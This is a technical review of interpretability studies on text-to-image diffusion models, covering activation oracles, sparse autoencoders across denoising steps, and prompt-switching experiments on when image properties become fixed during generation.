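The breed could be read most accurately partway through each network. Sparse autoencoders trained on the U-Net's activations gave a similar result. Bottleneck features grouped animals by position in the frame, while features from the second upsampling block grouped them by breed. The U-Net may still have information about the breed when accuracy drops at the bottleneck, because its skip connections carry detail around that layer.

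The best noise level depended on the task. Breeds and aircraft models were easiest to identify at low noise, while the broader categories of Caltech-101, such as ships and elephants, were easiest at an intermediate level. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra noise might make the activations more general, but leave this for further work. The result fits the coarse-to-fine order, since noise hides the detail that separates two breeds before it hides the outline of an elephant. At t = 0.2, however, most of the photograph is still visible, so these accuracies provide little evidence about the early steps of a generation.

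### Answering questions about an unfinished image

A probe or classifier can only predict the property it was trained to predict. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer any question about the finished image from activations recorded partway through generation. They call it a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle.

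The study used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer with 24 blocks, which made each image in 28 steps. After a given block, the unfinished image consists of 1,024 tokens of 1,536 numbers each, in a 32 by 32 grid. A small convolutional network condenses this grid to 8 by 8 and turns each of the 64 cells into a vector of the size that the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, uses for words. These vectors replace 64 placeholder words in front of the question, and the language model then answers as usual. The convolutional network is trained from scratch. The language model keeps its original weights and gains a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of extra trainable weights.

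For training, the researchers generated 500,000 images and used about 2.5 million question-answer pairs, most of which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote from the prompts and finished pictures. Two fifths of the pairs are about details in the prompt, such as what a person is repairing. The rest are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt asks only for a capital A. The researchers tried to remove questions whose wording gave away the answer.

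Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21, at noise times of 0.91, 0.77 and 0.47. At step 6, there is about ten times as much noise as image. They tested each oracle on 1,000 new generations, with 3,000 questions of each kind, and compared it with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures. It answered from the decoded predicted clean image, which is a fairer comparison than the noisy images Chen and colleagues used. Two controls kept the oracle but gave it activations from other generations or none at all. The percentages of correct answers at step 6 were:

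| What answers the question | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| Vision-language model with the decoded image | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |

The oracle also did better than these three baselines at steps 13 and 21. Its accuracy on details in the prompt stayed roughly level across the steps, while its accuracy on other details tended to rise.

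In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna also judged the answers, so it might have favoured wording like its own. The figures in the table come from a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which agreed with the first on over 90% of the oracle's answers. The researchers did not check either judge against human judgments.

### Where the correct answers come from

Some of the oracle's correct answers are guesses. Without activations, it still correctly answered 35.9% of the questions about details outside the prompt, so the activations add about 31 percentage points.

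Some of the information in the activations comes from the prompt. Stable Diffusion receives the prompt at every step, so the activations can contain "bicycle" simply because the prompt does. A language model given only the prompt answered roughly 80 to 90% of the questions about prompt details, far more than the oracle's 55.3%. Because the network also had the whole prompt as input, the oracle's low accuracy cannot show that the information is missing from the network. The oracle reads only image tokens, and some of the details it misses may be in the text tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues, which found that text tokens contain a lot of information about the finished image even at early steps.

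The prompt cannot account for all of the oracle's success. At all three steps, the oracle beat a vision-language model on details the prompt did not mention, even though that model received both the prompt and the decoded image.

A harder problem is that the oracle was trained on millions of questions about this model's pictures, while the vision-language model had no special training for blurred previews. Some of the gap between them may come from this difference in training rather than from information in the activations that the decoded image lacks. Training the same oracle on the noisy latents or predicted clean latents would help separate these explanations, but none of the reported baselines does this, and none uses a random network like the one Chen and colleagues used. The oracle has 197 million trainable weights, compared with 1,280 for a linear depth probe, so it could be amplifying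 faint traces that the denoiser has not yet turned into anything as definite as a colour or an object.

### The order in which properties become readable

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions about details the prompt didn't specify into 12 categories and compared accuracy at the three steps. Accuracy on layout, the presence of objects, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that these properties are determined early. It improved much more for texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact identity of objects. Most of the gain for materials and colours came between steps 6 and 13, while most of the gain for the number of objects came between steps 13 and 21.

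Most of this agrees with the coarse-to-fine order. The colour results may fit it too, because many of the colour questions concern a single item, such as a hat, and the colour of a small region is a finer detail than the overall palette. Wang and Vastola found that the palette follows from the early, nearly linear part of generation.

The order is weaker evidence of when the model makes each decision. A question with few plausible answers, such as whether a scene is bright or dim, is easier to guess at every step, so accuracy would have less room to improve. The comparison also involves three oracles, each trained separately and only once. An oracle trained for one step became less accurate at distant steps, so the same property may look quite different in the activations as generation proceeds.

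### Using the oracle to steer generation

If the oracle relied on patterns unrelated to how the model makes images, changing the model to alter the oracle's answers should not alter the pictures as intended. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a LoRA adapter to Stable Diffusion and training it through the oracle. For a pencil sketch, for example, they asked what medium the image was made in and trained the adapter to make "Pencil" more likely than "Photography". The loss for each question is

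log(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the average log probability per token of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one. The loss is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and falls to 0.05 at d = 3. A second term discourages changes in the oracle's answers about the main subject and its position.

They trained adapters for eight attributes, including watercolour, sepia and rain, using activations from step 6, and compared them with two alternatives. One used the same training but replaced the oracle with the vision-language model. The other, Concept Sliders, is an existing method that trains an adapter from a pair of contrasting phrases. Because any method can succeed by changing the whole picture, they compared success rates under limits on how different the images could look, as measured by DreamSim, a learned metric.

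| Limit on image change | Oracle | Concept Sliders | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

The advantage over Concept Sliders is large only under the tightest limit, and part of it may come from how the researchers chose the steering strength. For each method, they picked the best strength that stayed within the limit, using the same 32 prompts per attribute on which they reported the results. They tried six strengths for the oracle but only four for Concept Sliders, each double the last. With steps that large, a method can easily have no useful setting just below the limit. For watercolour, Concept Sliders' success rose from 0.19 at a limit of 0.3 to 1.00 at a limit of 0.4.

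Even so, the oracle's answers can clearly be used to guide changes to the pictures. This result is weaker evidence that the original model uses the activations the oracle reads, because the adapter changes attention in 21 blocks at all 28 steps, whereas Chen and colleagues edited chosen activations and left the weights alone.

### Tracing an attribute to components

The oracle can also help find the parts of the model that affect an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. They scored 1,375 components, mostly attention heads, using attribution patching. A component's score is the difference in its output between the two generations, multiplied by the effect of each unit of difference on the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue". If an output differs by 2 and each unit raises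 the preference by 0.1, the component scores 0.2. Because the effect per unit can vary, they averaged it over 32 points between the two generations.

To check the scores, they generated one image of a pair and, at every step, replaced the outputs of the top components with those from the other image's generation. Over 80 pairs covering five attributes, swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and swapping 32 changed it in 86%. Swapping the same numbers of random components changed it in 8% and 13%. For components found through the vision-language model, the rates were 33% and 60%, though for door colour these components worked about as well as the oracle's.

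Early MLPs, layers that process each token separately, had some of the highest scores for every attribute, especially the one in the first block. That block receives the noisy latent directly, so swapping its output at every step could transfer much of the other image along with the colour of its door. The swapped images did come to resemble the other image overall, so a successful swap does not show that a component is specific to the attribute.

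A further test addressed this by attaching the steering adapter to only eight components. On average, 34% of images showed the desired attribute when the adapter was attached to the top eight components for that attribute, compared with 17% for the top eight for a different attribute and 8% for eight random ones. The chosen components therefore have some influence specific to the attribute, though it varies widely. Steering them turned photographs into oil paintings 60% of the time but made dry subjects wet only 12% of the time.

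## Sparse autoencoders applied across the denoising steps

Yamamoto and colleagues' oracle can answer questions about an unfinished image, but researchers have to think of the questions first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead gives them a list of patterns that recur in the activations, and they then work out what each pattern represents. The method became popular in research on language models. In a diffusion model, the same layer produces new activations at every denoising step, so researchers also have to decide how patterns at different steps relate to each other. Four research groups have each handled this differently.

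### How a sparse autoencoder works

At one location in the middle layers of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a layer has 1,280 activations. The network must represent far more than 1,280 things. According to the superposition hypothesis, it gives each thing a direction in the space of activations, and adds up the directions of the few things present. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Given the activations x, it computes

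z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, often 5,120, and gives each feature a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k highest. The result, z, is a list of coefficients, nearly all zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training learns both matrices and the offset b by minimising the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖².

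For example, there might be two activations, x = (1.2, 1.5), and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero and the encoder uses the same directions, the features' scores are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.92. With k = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the reconstruction is 1.92 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.15, 1.54), with a squared error of about 0.004. Without the third feature, the best single feature would give (0, 1.5), with a squared error of 1.44.

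Some features may stop reaching the top k during training and never become active again. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi's *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) counters this with a second loss, which trains long-inactive features to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave.

Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Most of the SAEs described here reconstruct a block's update (its output minus its input), so their features describe only what the block adds to its input.

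### Naming a feature

The directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, called features, don't come with names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the images in which it is most active and looking for what they share. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) also mapped where in an image each feature was active, and turned features up or down to see how the image changed.

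A person can't name thousands of features, so some researchers have a language model do it. Tinaz and colleagues object that the names reflect the model's weaknesses in counting and spatial reasoning, that they depend on how the instructions are worded, and that using more than a few dozen images per feature costs too much.

Their own method uses vision models to outline and name the objects in images generated from 40,000 prompts. A feature gets an object's name if the area where it is active and the area inside the object's outline have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. One feature can have several names, such as "grass", "lawn" and "golf course". The average of their word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) summarizes them.

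Feature names come from the finished image, even at the first step. A feature named "grass" at t = 1 is active where grass will later appear, but it might respond to something much simpler, such as the lower half of the frame. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the image showed. They suspect that these features serve only to reduce the SAE's reconstruction error.

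### Training on one step and reusing the dictionary

Surkov and colleagues avoided having to deal with multiple denoising steps by starting with SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can produce an image in a single step. They ran it on 1.5 million prompts and trained a separate SAE on each of four blocks. Their best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

They then applied the same SAEs, without retraining, to SDXL Turbo with four steps and to ordinary SDXL with 20. Across 100 generated images, the explained variance stayed high at every step, and the set of active features changed little after the early steps. They also trained an SAE on one-step activations from the transformer Flux-schnell and showed examples of its features changing images that the related model Flux-dev made in 25 steps.

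This suggests that many directions remain useful across noise levels, which is plausible because the denoiser has the same weights at every level. However, a dictionary reused from one step contains only features that were active in that step. High explained variance limits how much the dictionary can be missing, but it does not show that a direction means the same thing at early and late steps.

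One-step generation may also obscure when different features of an image form. Surkov and colleagues note that earlier work on many-step models found that composition settles before material and style. In SDXL Turbo, they found a similar progression from one block to the next within a single run of the denoiser.

To test whether a feature affects the image, they add its direction to the activations in a chosen area. In ordinary SDXL this needs care because of classifier-free guidance. Suppose the addition changes the denoiser's noise estimate by δ, both with and without the prompt. The guided estimate then changes by

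(1 + w)δ − wδ = δ

If the researcher adds the feature only in the run with the prompt, the change is (1 + w)δ. If they also subtract it in the run without the prompt, the change is (1 + 2w)δ. With w = 2, these changes are 3δ and 5δ, compared with δ if they add the feature in both runs. Surkov and colleagues found that a "tiger texture" feature had no visible effect when they added it in both runs, even at double strength. Adding it in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the other worked best.

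They also built a benchmark, RIEBench, for transferring features between two generations that start from the same noise. For example, one prompt might describe a pig with big eyes and the other a bunny with big eyes. The researchers rank the features by how much more active they are for the pig than for the bunny, add the top ones to the bunny's generation and subtract those typical of the bunny. They measure success with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and side effects with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look.

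For a given amount of visual change, SAE features brought the image closer to the new prompt than individual neurons did in every kind of edit tested except deleting objects, or eight of nine. The features also beat a simpler method that transfers the whole difference in activations, although Surkov and colleagues call that method highly effective too. As they transferred more features, the SAE edits approached the simpler method's results. This is expected because all the features together add up to the reconstructed activations. An SAE's benefit is that it allows a partial transfer.

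### A separate dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a deterministic sampler and 50 steps. They trained separate SAEs for the first step, the middle step (t = 0.5) and the last step, in three blocks at or next to the U-Net's bottleneck. Each SAE had 5,120 features, with 10 or 20 active at a time.

To predict the layout, they took the most active features at each location and looked up their word vectors. They marked the location as part of an object if these vectors were similar enough to the vector for that object's noun in the prompt. They tested this on 5,000 new prompts. With bottleneck features from the first step, the average IoU between the predicted and actual outlines was about 0.26, although the predicted clean image at that step shows nothing recognisable. The score had levelled off by the middle step.

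An IoU of 0.26 indicates only a rough position. A square outline of the right size gets this score if it is shifted sideways by 59% of its width. An IoU of 0.26 is equivalent to a Dice coefficient of 0.41, whereas Chen and colleagues' linear probe reached a Dice coefficient of 0.84, though at step 5 of 15 rather than the first step. The score is low partly because the bottleneck grid has only 8 by 8 locations, and the block just after the bottleneck generally gave more accurate outlines.

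Tinaz and colleagues give no chance score for comparison in their paper's text or appendices. When Tang and colleagues tested attention maps on a different set of images, marking the whole image scored 0.204, so 0.26 may not be far above a trivial guess. A better baseline would place each object where it usually appears, with sky at the top and grass at the bottom. Features from the run without the prompt also predicted the layout at the first step, though less accurately. The prompt's direct influence on the activations therefore can't explain the whole result, but the objects' usual positions still might.

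Their interventions are better evidence about timing. In one test, they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the image, using ten objects and all four quarters. In another, they used 1,000 prompts and added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach or a painting at every location. They counted an edit as successful if it raised the CLIP similarity to the target at all. Early edits covered t = 1 to 0.6, middle edits 0.6 to 0.2, and late edits 0.2 to 0.

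| Stage of edit | Object in chosen quarter (chance 25%) | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | Visual change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Style edits made in the early denoising steps rearranged the image without giving it the intended style. In the middle steps, they changed the style and mostly kept the layout, and in the late steps they changed only small details of texture. Edits in the middle steps could no longer reliably change an object's position, but they could sometimes change the content. In one case, an attempt to move a large book turned a teacup in the target area into a second book.

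The object edit that Tinaz and colleagues apply differs from the one they describe. They want to set the coefficients of the object's features to a strength β inside the chosen quarter and to 0 elsewhere. Decoding the edited coefficients would introduce the SAE's reconstruction error, so they change the activations directly, adding β times each feature's direction inside the quarter and subtracting the direction once everywhere else. They call the two edits equivalent, but this is true only if every coefficient started at 0 inside and 1 outside. If β is 10 and a coefficient starts at 3, the direct edit gives 13 inside instead of 10, and 2 outside instead of 0. A coefficient that is already 0 outside becomes −1, a value the SAE can never produce. An exact version would add (β − z) times the direction inside and subtract z times the direction outside, where z is the feature's original coefficient.

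At early steps β was 4,000, further multiplied by the overall size of the coefficients at each location. As the formula is written, this makes the addition inside the quarter vastly larger than the subtraction outside it, so the edit must work mainly by adding "dog" to one area, not by removing it from the others. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the edit had to be this strong because skip connections and the run without the prompt carry information around the edited block.

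The stages also differ in more than timing. For objects, β was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, and the late stage had half as many steps as the others. Tinaz and colleagues say further tuning could probably improve the results. For styles, they chose the features at the middle step, partly by looking at images, and found counterparts for the other steps by comparing word vectors. Poor matches could therefore explain some of the weaker results at early and late steps.

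The finding about position is the better supported of the two, because Chen and colleagues also found, using linear probes, that their edits moved objects effectively only at early steps.

### A dictionary that receives the noise level

With separate dictionaries, feature 10 at one step has no built-in connection to feature 10 at another. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, instead trained one dictionary for all noise levels and gave the SAE the noise level as an extra input. The SAE adjusts the activations according to

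x_mod = x(1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and shift from the timestep t. Applying them removes some of the differences between noise levels that affect all activations alike. For example, an activation might typically be 2 at a noisy level and 4 at a clean one. A scale of 1 doubles it at the noisy level and a scale of 0 leaves it unchanged at the clean one, so it is typically 4 at both and the dictionary doesn't need separate features for the two levels.

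Huang and colleagues tested this on PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, with a separate SAE for each of its 28 layers. On new images, the average reconstruction error was 0.0102, compared with 0.0123 for an ordinary SAE trained on the same noise levels. The cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.944, compared with 0.935 for the ordinary SAE. When they trained on a random sixteenth of the image tokens, the difference was smaller, at 0.964 compared with 0.962. An ordinary SAE can therefore work almost as well across many noise levels, which fits with Surkov and colleagues' success in reusing theirs.

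However, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well and still need many features to do it. The largest dictionaries had 73,728 features and a reported sparsity of 5%. If that means 5% of features are active at once, each activation is a sum of about 3,700 features, far too many for a person to inspect.

The paper shows features for properties such as "near", "far" and "shadow", and for parts of objects, such as an eagle's beak. The researchers found them by collecting 1,000 images that share a property and looking for matching features. This method shows that the dictionary contains features for these properties, but it doesn't measure what share of all its features have a clear meaning.

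*TIDE*'s "temporal-aware" SAEs are also less informative about time than their name suggests. Their training activations come from photographs with noise added, each at a single noise level, rather than from successive steps of one generation. A preprint of *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) lists an additional loss that penalises differences between neighbouring steps. This loss encourages features to change smoothly over time, so smooth change in the features would not be evidence that the denoiser works smoothly. The preprint does report abrupt changes in the features around the step where outlines form, even though the loss would tend to suppress them.

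### A dictionary of whole trajectories

In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from several denoising steps together. They generated 50,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 50 steps for each, and saved the activations of one bottleneck block at six of the steps, spread evenly from t = 0.98 to almost 0. For each location, they joined the six sets of 1,280 activations into one list of 7,680 numbers. Each feature is therefore a sequence of six directions, one for each saved step, and a single coefficient gives the strength of the whole sequence.

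The difficulty is that activations at neighbouring steps are very similar. An SAE trained on the raw lists uses most of its capacity to describe what carries over from step to step, and its features spread across the whole generation. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear formula that predicts the activations at each saved step, a_i, from those at the one before, and kept only what the formula missed:

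r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + c_i)

The matrix W_i and offset c_i are fitted separately for each transition and location. This formula predicted 67% of the variance at the last five saved steps, compared with 57% when assuming no change. The SAE is then trained on the first set of activations and the five residuals r_i.

Suppose one activation takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and the formula predicts each value by multiplying the previous one by 0.8. The residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, because the activation jumps at the third saved step and then fades as predicted. An SAE trained on the raw values needs a feature that covers four steps, while one trained on the residuals needs a feature that covers only one.

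Apart from a rescaling, training on residuals is mathematically the same as training on the raw activations with a different measure of error. If an SAE misses the pattern in the example completely, its squared error is 2.31 on the raw values but 1 on the residuals, because the residual measure doesn't penalise the same omission again at later steps.

Yeung and colleagues measured how much each feature changes at each of the five transitions, beyond what the linear formula predicts. For 64% of the features, at least three fifths of this change occurred at one transition, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on raw trajectories. This comparison favours their method, because its training uses the same linear formula. When they instead measured the plain difference between neighbouring steps, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

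A feature tied to one transition does not necessarily have a clear meaning. A fixed rule selected eight late features as candidates, and only one had top images that all showed the same kind of object. The paper illustrates that feature with six images of necklaces on display busts.

### Dating a change made during generation

To check whether the features record when something happens, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They tested 290 prompt pairs at four switching times each, for 1,160 cases. For each case, they compared the coefficients with those from a generation without the switch, took the five features that changed most, and combined their timing profiles to estimate when the switch happened.

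The estimate was correct in 60% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Estimates from the SAE trained on raw trajectories were correct in only 25% of cases, because nearly all of them pointed to the first transition. As a control, the researchers used the second prompt from the start, and the estimate correctly pointed to the first transition in 260 of 290 cases.

The 60% figure depends on the method used to choose and combine the features. The analysis specified in advance used the features most useful to a trained classifier, weighted by their contribution to its answer. It gave 36%, which is still above the 25% for raw trajectories but well below 60%. The main method gave 46% when it used plain differences between steps instead of the linear formula.

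A separate test compared several kinds of dictionary on the same model by training a classifier to recover the switching time from the change in coefficients. The second column of the table shows the results when the classifier uses only the five most informative features.

| Dictionary | Correct, all features | Correct, five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, residuals |
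|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories, residuals | 45% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Trajectories, raw activations | 31% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| One per step, residuals | 63% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Separate dictionaries for each step are best at identifying when the switch happens if the classifier can use all the features, because each feature exists at only one step and its activity shows which step it is. Unlike them, the trajectory dictionary can follow one feature through a generation, and with five features it identifies the timing about as well.

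Earlier switches also change the image more, so the size of the change is a clue to the timing. When Yeung and colleagues removed this clue, accuracy for the residual trajectories rose to 54%, while accuracy for the raw ones fell to 27%, close to chance. The same classifier reached 60% on the activations themselves, without an SAE. The SAE therefore preserves most of the timing information in a sparser form, but doesn't reveal any that was otherwise hidden.

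The researchers repeated the test on DiT-XL by switching the class label at one of three times. With five features, their method identified the time of the switch correctly in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE and 33% expected by chance. The two methods were about equal once the researchers removed the size of the change. That size, a single number, was more accurate than the features, giving the right answer about 85% of the time for their method and 90% for the TIDE-style SAE.

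### Objections to the method

The dictionaries leave out much of what they are meant to describe. The coefficients of Yeung and colleagues' SAE account for only 47% of the variance in the raw activations, and Tinaz and colleagues' bottleneck SAEs explain 57 to 63% with 20 active features. If a concept has no feature in the dictionary, the denoiser may still represent it in the unexplained part.

Yeung and colleagues reply that the 0.47 figure includes errors carried forward from earlier steps. If each step starts from the true activations of the previous one, the linear formula alone explains 0.67 of the variance at later steps. Their SAE raises this to 0.76, and the raw SAE raises it to 0.72. This answers the complaint that their SAE is worse than the raw one, but most of the 0.76 comes from the linear formula, not the features.

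More active features would also improve the reconstruction, as Surkov and colleagues found, but would make the description longer and harder to read. Reconstruction error matters less for interventions. Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues add directions to the original activations, so the part that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct stays in the network.

Another way to judge what the autoencoder misses is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and run the rest of the denoiser. Huang and colleagues report that this left PixArt-α's denoising loss close to its original value. This test gives better evidence than explained variance because it measures an effect on the output. But an average loss can still fail to reflect important changes, as the error per pixel did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

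A deeper objection is that the features depend on the training objective. Yeung and colleagues trained two trajectory SAEs on the same generations, with the same design, dictionary size and number of active features, changing only the measure of error. One produced features tied to single transitions, while the other produced features that mostly spread over the whole generation. Neither timing pattern necessarily shows how the denoiser itself divides up the work.

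Yeung and colleagues accept this and argue that researchers should choose the objective to suit their question. For studying when something enters a generation, the prompt switch provides a check independent of the SAE, since its true time is known. They also converted both dictionaries' outputs back into activations and expressed them in the same terms. The residual version still dated the switch better, by 44% to 34%. The size of this advantage depends on other choices, though. With all features available to the classifier, it was 19 percentage points for a dictionary of 1,920 features but only 2 points, within the margin of error, for one of 15,360. They trained only one SAE of each kind, so the results don't show how much the features vary between training runs.

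Each SAE also covers only one layer. Yeung and colleagues studied a single layer in each model, and the other groups trained a separate SAE for each layer or block. A feature that enters at one layer and changes form at the next would appear as two unrelated features. Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to be easier to edit because they lack the U-Net's skip connections. But transformer blocks also add their updates to a running total, so information can still bypass a block unchanged. In Flux-schnell, Surkov and colleagues got high-quality edits by adding a feature after every layer from the 18th onward. As a next step, they suggest crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for several layers.

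Some doubts about this use of SAEs come from work on language models. An ordinary SAE treats each activation as unrelated to the ones before it, although neighbouring words, like neighbouring denoising steps, are closely related. Yeung and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that try to correct this for text. Bhalla and colleagues encourage features to stay consistent across neighbouring words, and Lubana and colleagues separate the part of each activation that the context predicts from the part that is new, much as Yeung and colleagues do for denoising steps. If ordinary SAEs miss such structure in text, their features may also misrepresent how an image is generated.

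It is also unclear how much an SAE improves on simpler methods. Yeung and colleagues steered images towards a new prompt with several kinds of SAE, and also without one, by adding the average difference in activations directly. For the same amount of visual change, their SAE raised CLIP similarity by 0.34 and the direct method raised it by 0.32, with margins of error many times larger than the difference. Surkov and colleagues found a clearer advantage for SAE features in SDXL Turbo, so the benefit may depend on the model and on how researchers select features. Neither result settles whether the features match the denoiser's own units of computation. A control like Chen and colleagues' network with random weights would help by showing how many nameable features an SAE finds in an untrained denoiser, but neither Tinaz and colleagues nor Yeung and colleagues report one.

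## How long a prompt change can still alter the image

The simplest way to intervene in a generation is to change the prompt partway through. A model might start with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch at a later step to "a realistic photo of an old person". If the finished image shows an old person, the switch came early enough. Repeating the generation with the switch at progressively later steps shows how long the model can still add that property.

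### Early prompt-switching experiments

In one of the first demonstrations, *eDiff-I* (2022) showed that switching the prompt in the last 7% of denoising left the image unchanged, while switching it in the first 40% changed the image completely. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave Stable Diffusion a prompt without a style for the early steps and added the style later. This kept the image's content but changed its look, and earlier switches changed the look more.

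Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, used the new prompt from the start but copied in the original image's cross-attention maps for some or all of the steps. Copying them in the early steps was enough to preserve the composition. When they copied the maps at every step, the old shapes could override the new prompt, so that a prompt for a car produced a bicycle.

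Users of these methods had to find a good switching point by trial and error. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which switches prompts to merge two subjects, found that the best point depends strongly on the prompts. If the two subjects look very different, an early switch erases the first and a late one leaves out the second.

### Why a late change fails

The data with only two clean values, −1 and +1, show why a prompt change must come before a certain point to alter the image. Suppose +1 means the person is old. The original prompt makes both values equally likely, and the new prompt makes +1 nine times as likely as −1. Assume also that the sampler is deterministic and the denoiser is ideal.

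A generation at x = −0.5 when σ = 1 will end at −1 under the original prompt. Changing the prompt at this point moves the predicted clean value from −0.46 to 0.54, and the generation ends at +1. If the prompt instead changes at σ = 0.5, when x is about −0.65, the prediction moves only from −0.99 to −0.91, and the generation still ends at −1. The new prompt is equally strong in both cases, but the noisy value is much stronger evidence for −1 at σ = 0.5.

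Measurements inside real networks also show the text losing influence. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced the activity of 20 features in FLUX.1-schnell back to text tokens and image tokens. The text's share of the influence fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell less, from 91.5% to 36.1%. *ELROND* (2026) found that the gradient reaching a word of the prompt is largest at early steps, when small changes to that word have the most effect.

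### Insertion-success curves

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, used prompt switching as a systematic measurement. They tested three ordinary diffusion models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-α) and two rectified-flow models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev). Their test set of about 800 descriptions placed each concept in eight contexts, such as a river in a landscape or in a street.

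For each description, the experiment generated images from 100 starting seeds at every possible switching step. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL 3B, answered a yes-or-no question about each finished image, such as "Is the weather snowy?" The share of yes answers at each switching step is called the concept insertion success, and it falls as the switch comes later.

Two crossing points, τ50 and τ70, summarise each curve. Here τ is the share of generation steps left, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. τ50 marks the latest prompt switch that still adds the concept 50% of the time, and τ70 marks the latest that adds it 70% of the time. A high τ50 therefore means an early deadline for the switch, and a small gap between the two points means that the chance of success drops sharply as the switch gets later.

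The test works only if the image would lack the concept without the switch. For example, a plain prompt for a landscape often produces mountains, so a mountain in the final image would not show that the switch had an effect. Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds that already produced the concept. If too few seeds remained, they also used negative guidance, which steers the original generation away from the concept. This steering could make the concept harder to add later, so the deadlines for such concepts may be too early.

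The curves held up well in several checks. The four vision-language models used as judges gave closely matching results for animals, and five wordings of the prompts gave similar curves in each of three categories. Trials with 1,000 seeds showed that 100 were enough. However, comparing the judges would not reveal a mistake they all make.

The crossing points also depend on how well a model can draw a concept. For "creative" and "art", success was only about 80% even at the start of the curve. Such a concept can lose only an eighth of its initial success before it falls below 70%, while one that starts at 100% can lose almost a third. The concept that starts lower will cross 70% earlier, even if both fade at the same rate. A curve that never reaches a level has no crossing point there and is left out of the category average, so the τ50 and τ70 averages can cover different sets of concepts.

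### Which properties settle first

Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had the earliest deadlines, and their success rates fell sharply. Age and gender generally settled in the middle of generation. Accessories, such as glasses, were among the last. This table shows their average crossing points as the share of steps left:

| Model | 50% success | 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
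| SDXL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, switching the prompt after 27 of 50 steps added an accessory about half the time, and switching after 21 steps did so 70% of the time. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a switch could still change accessories much later than physical traits, whose 50% point was 0.69.

Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, found a similar order without switching prompts. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from "a wooden chair" and from the same prompt with an added detail. At each step, they compared the denoiser's errors under the two prompts to estimate how clearly the noisy latent belonged to one of them. The prompts became distinguishable early when the added detail was blue walls or a black-and-white picture, and later when it was a cat or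 a window. They warn that changing a few words can alter more of the image than intended, so the timing may partly reflect changes other than the added detail.

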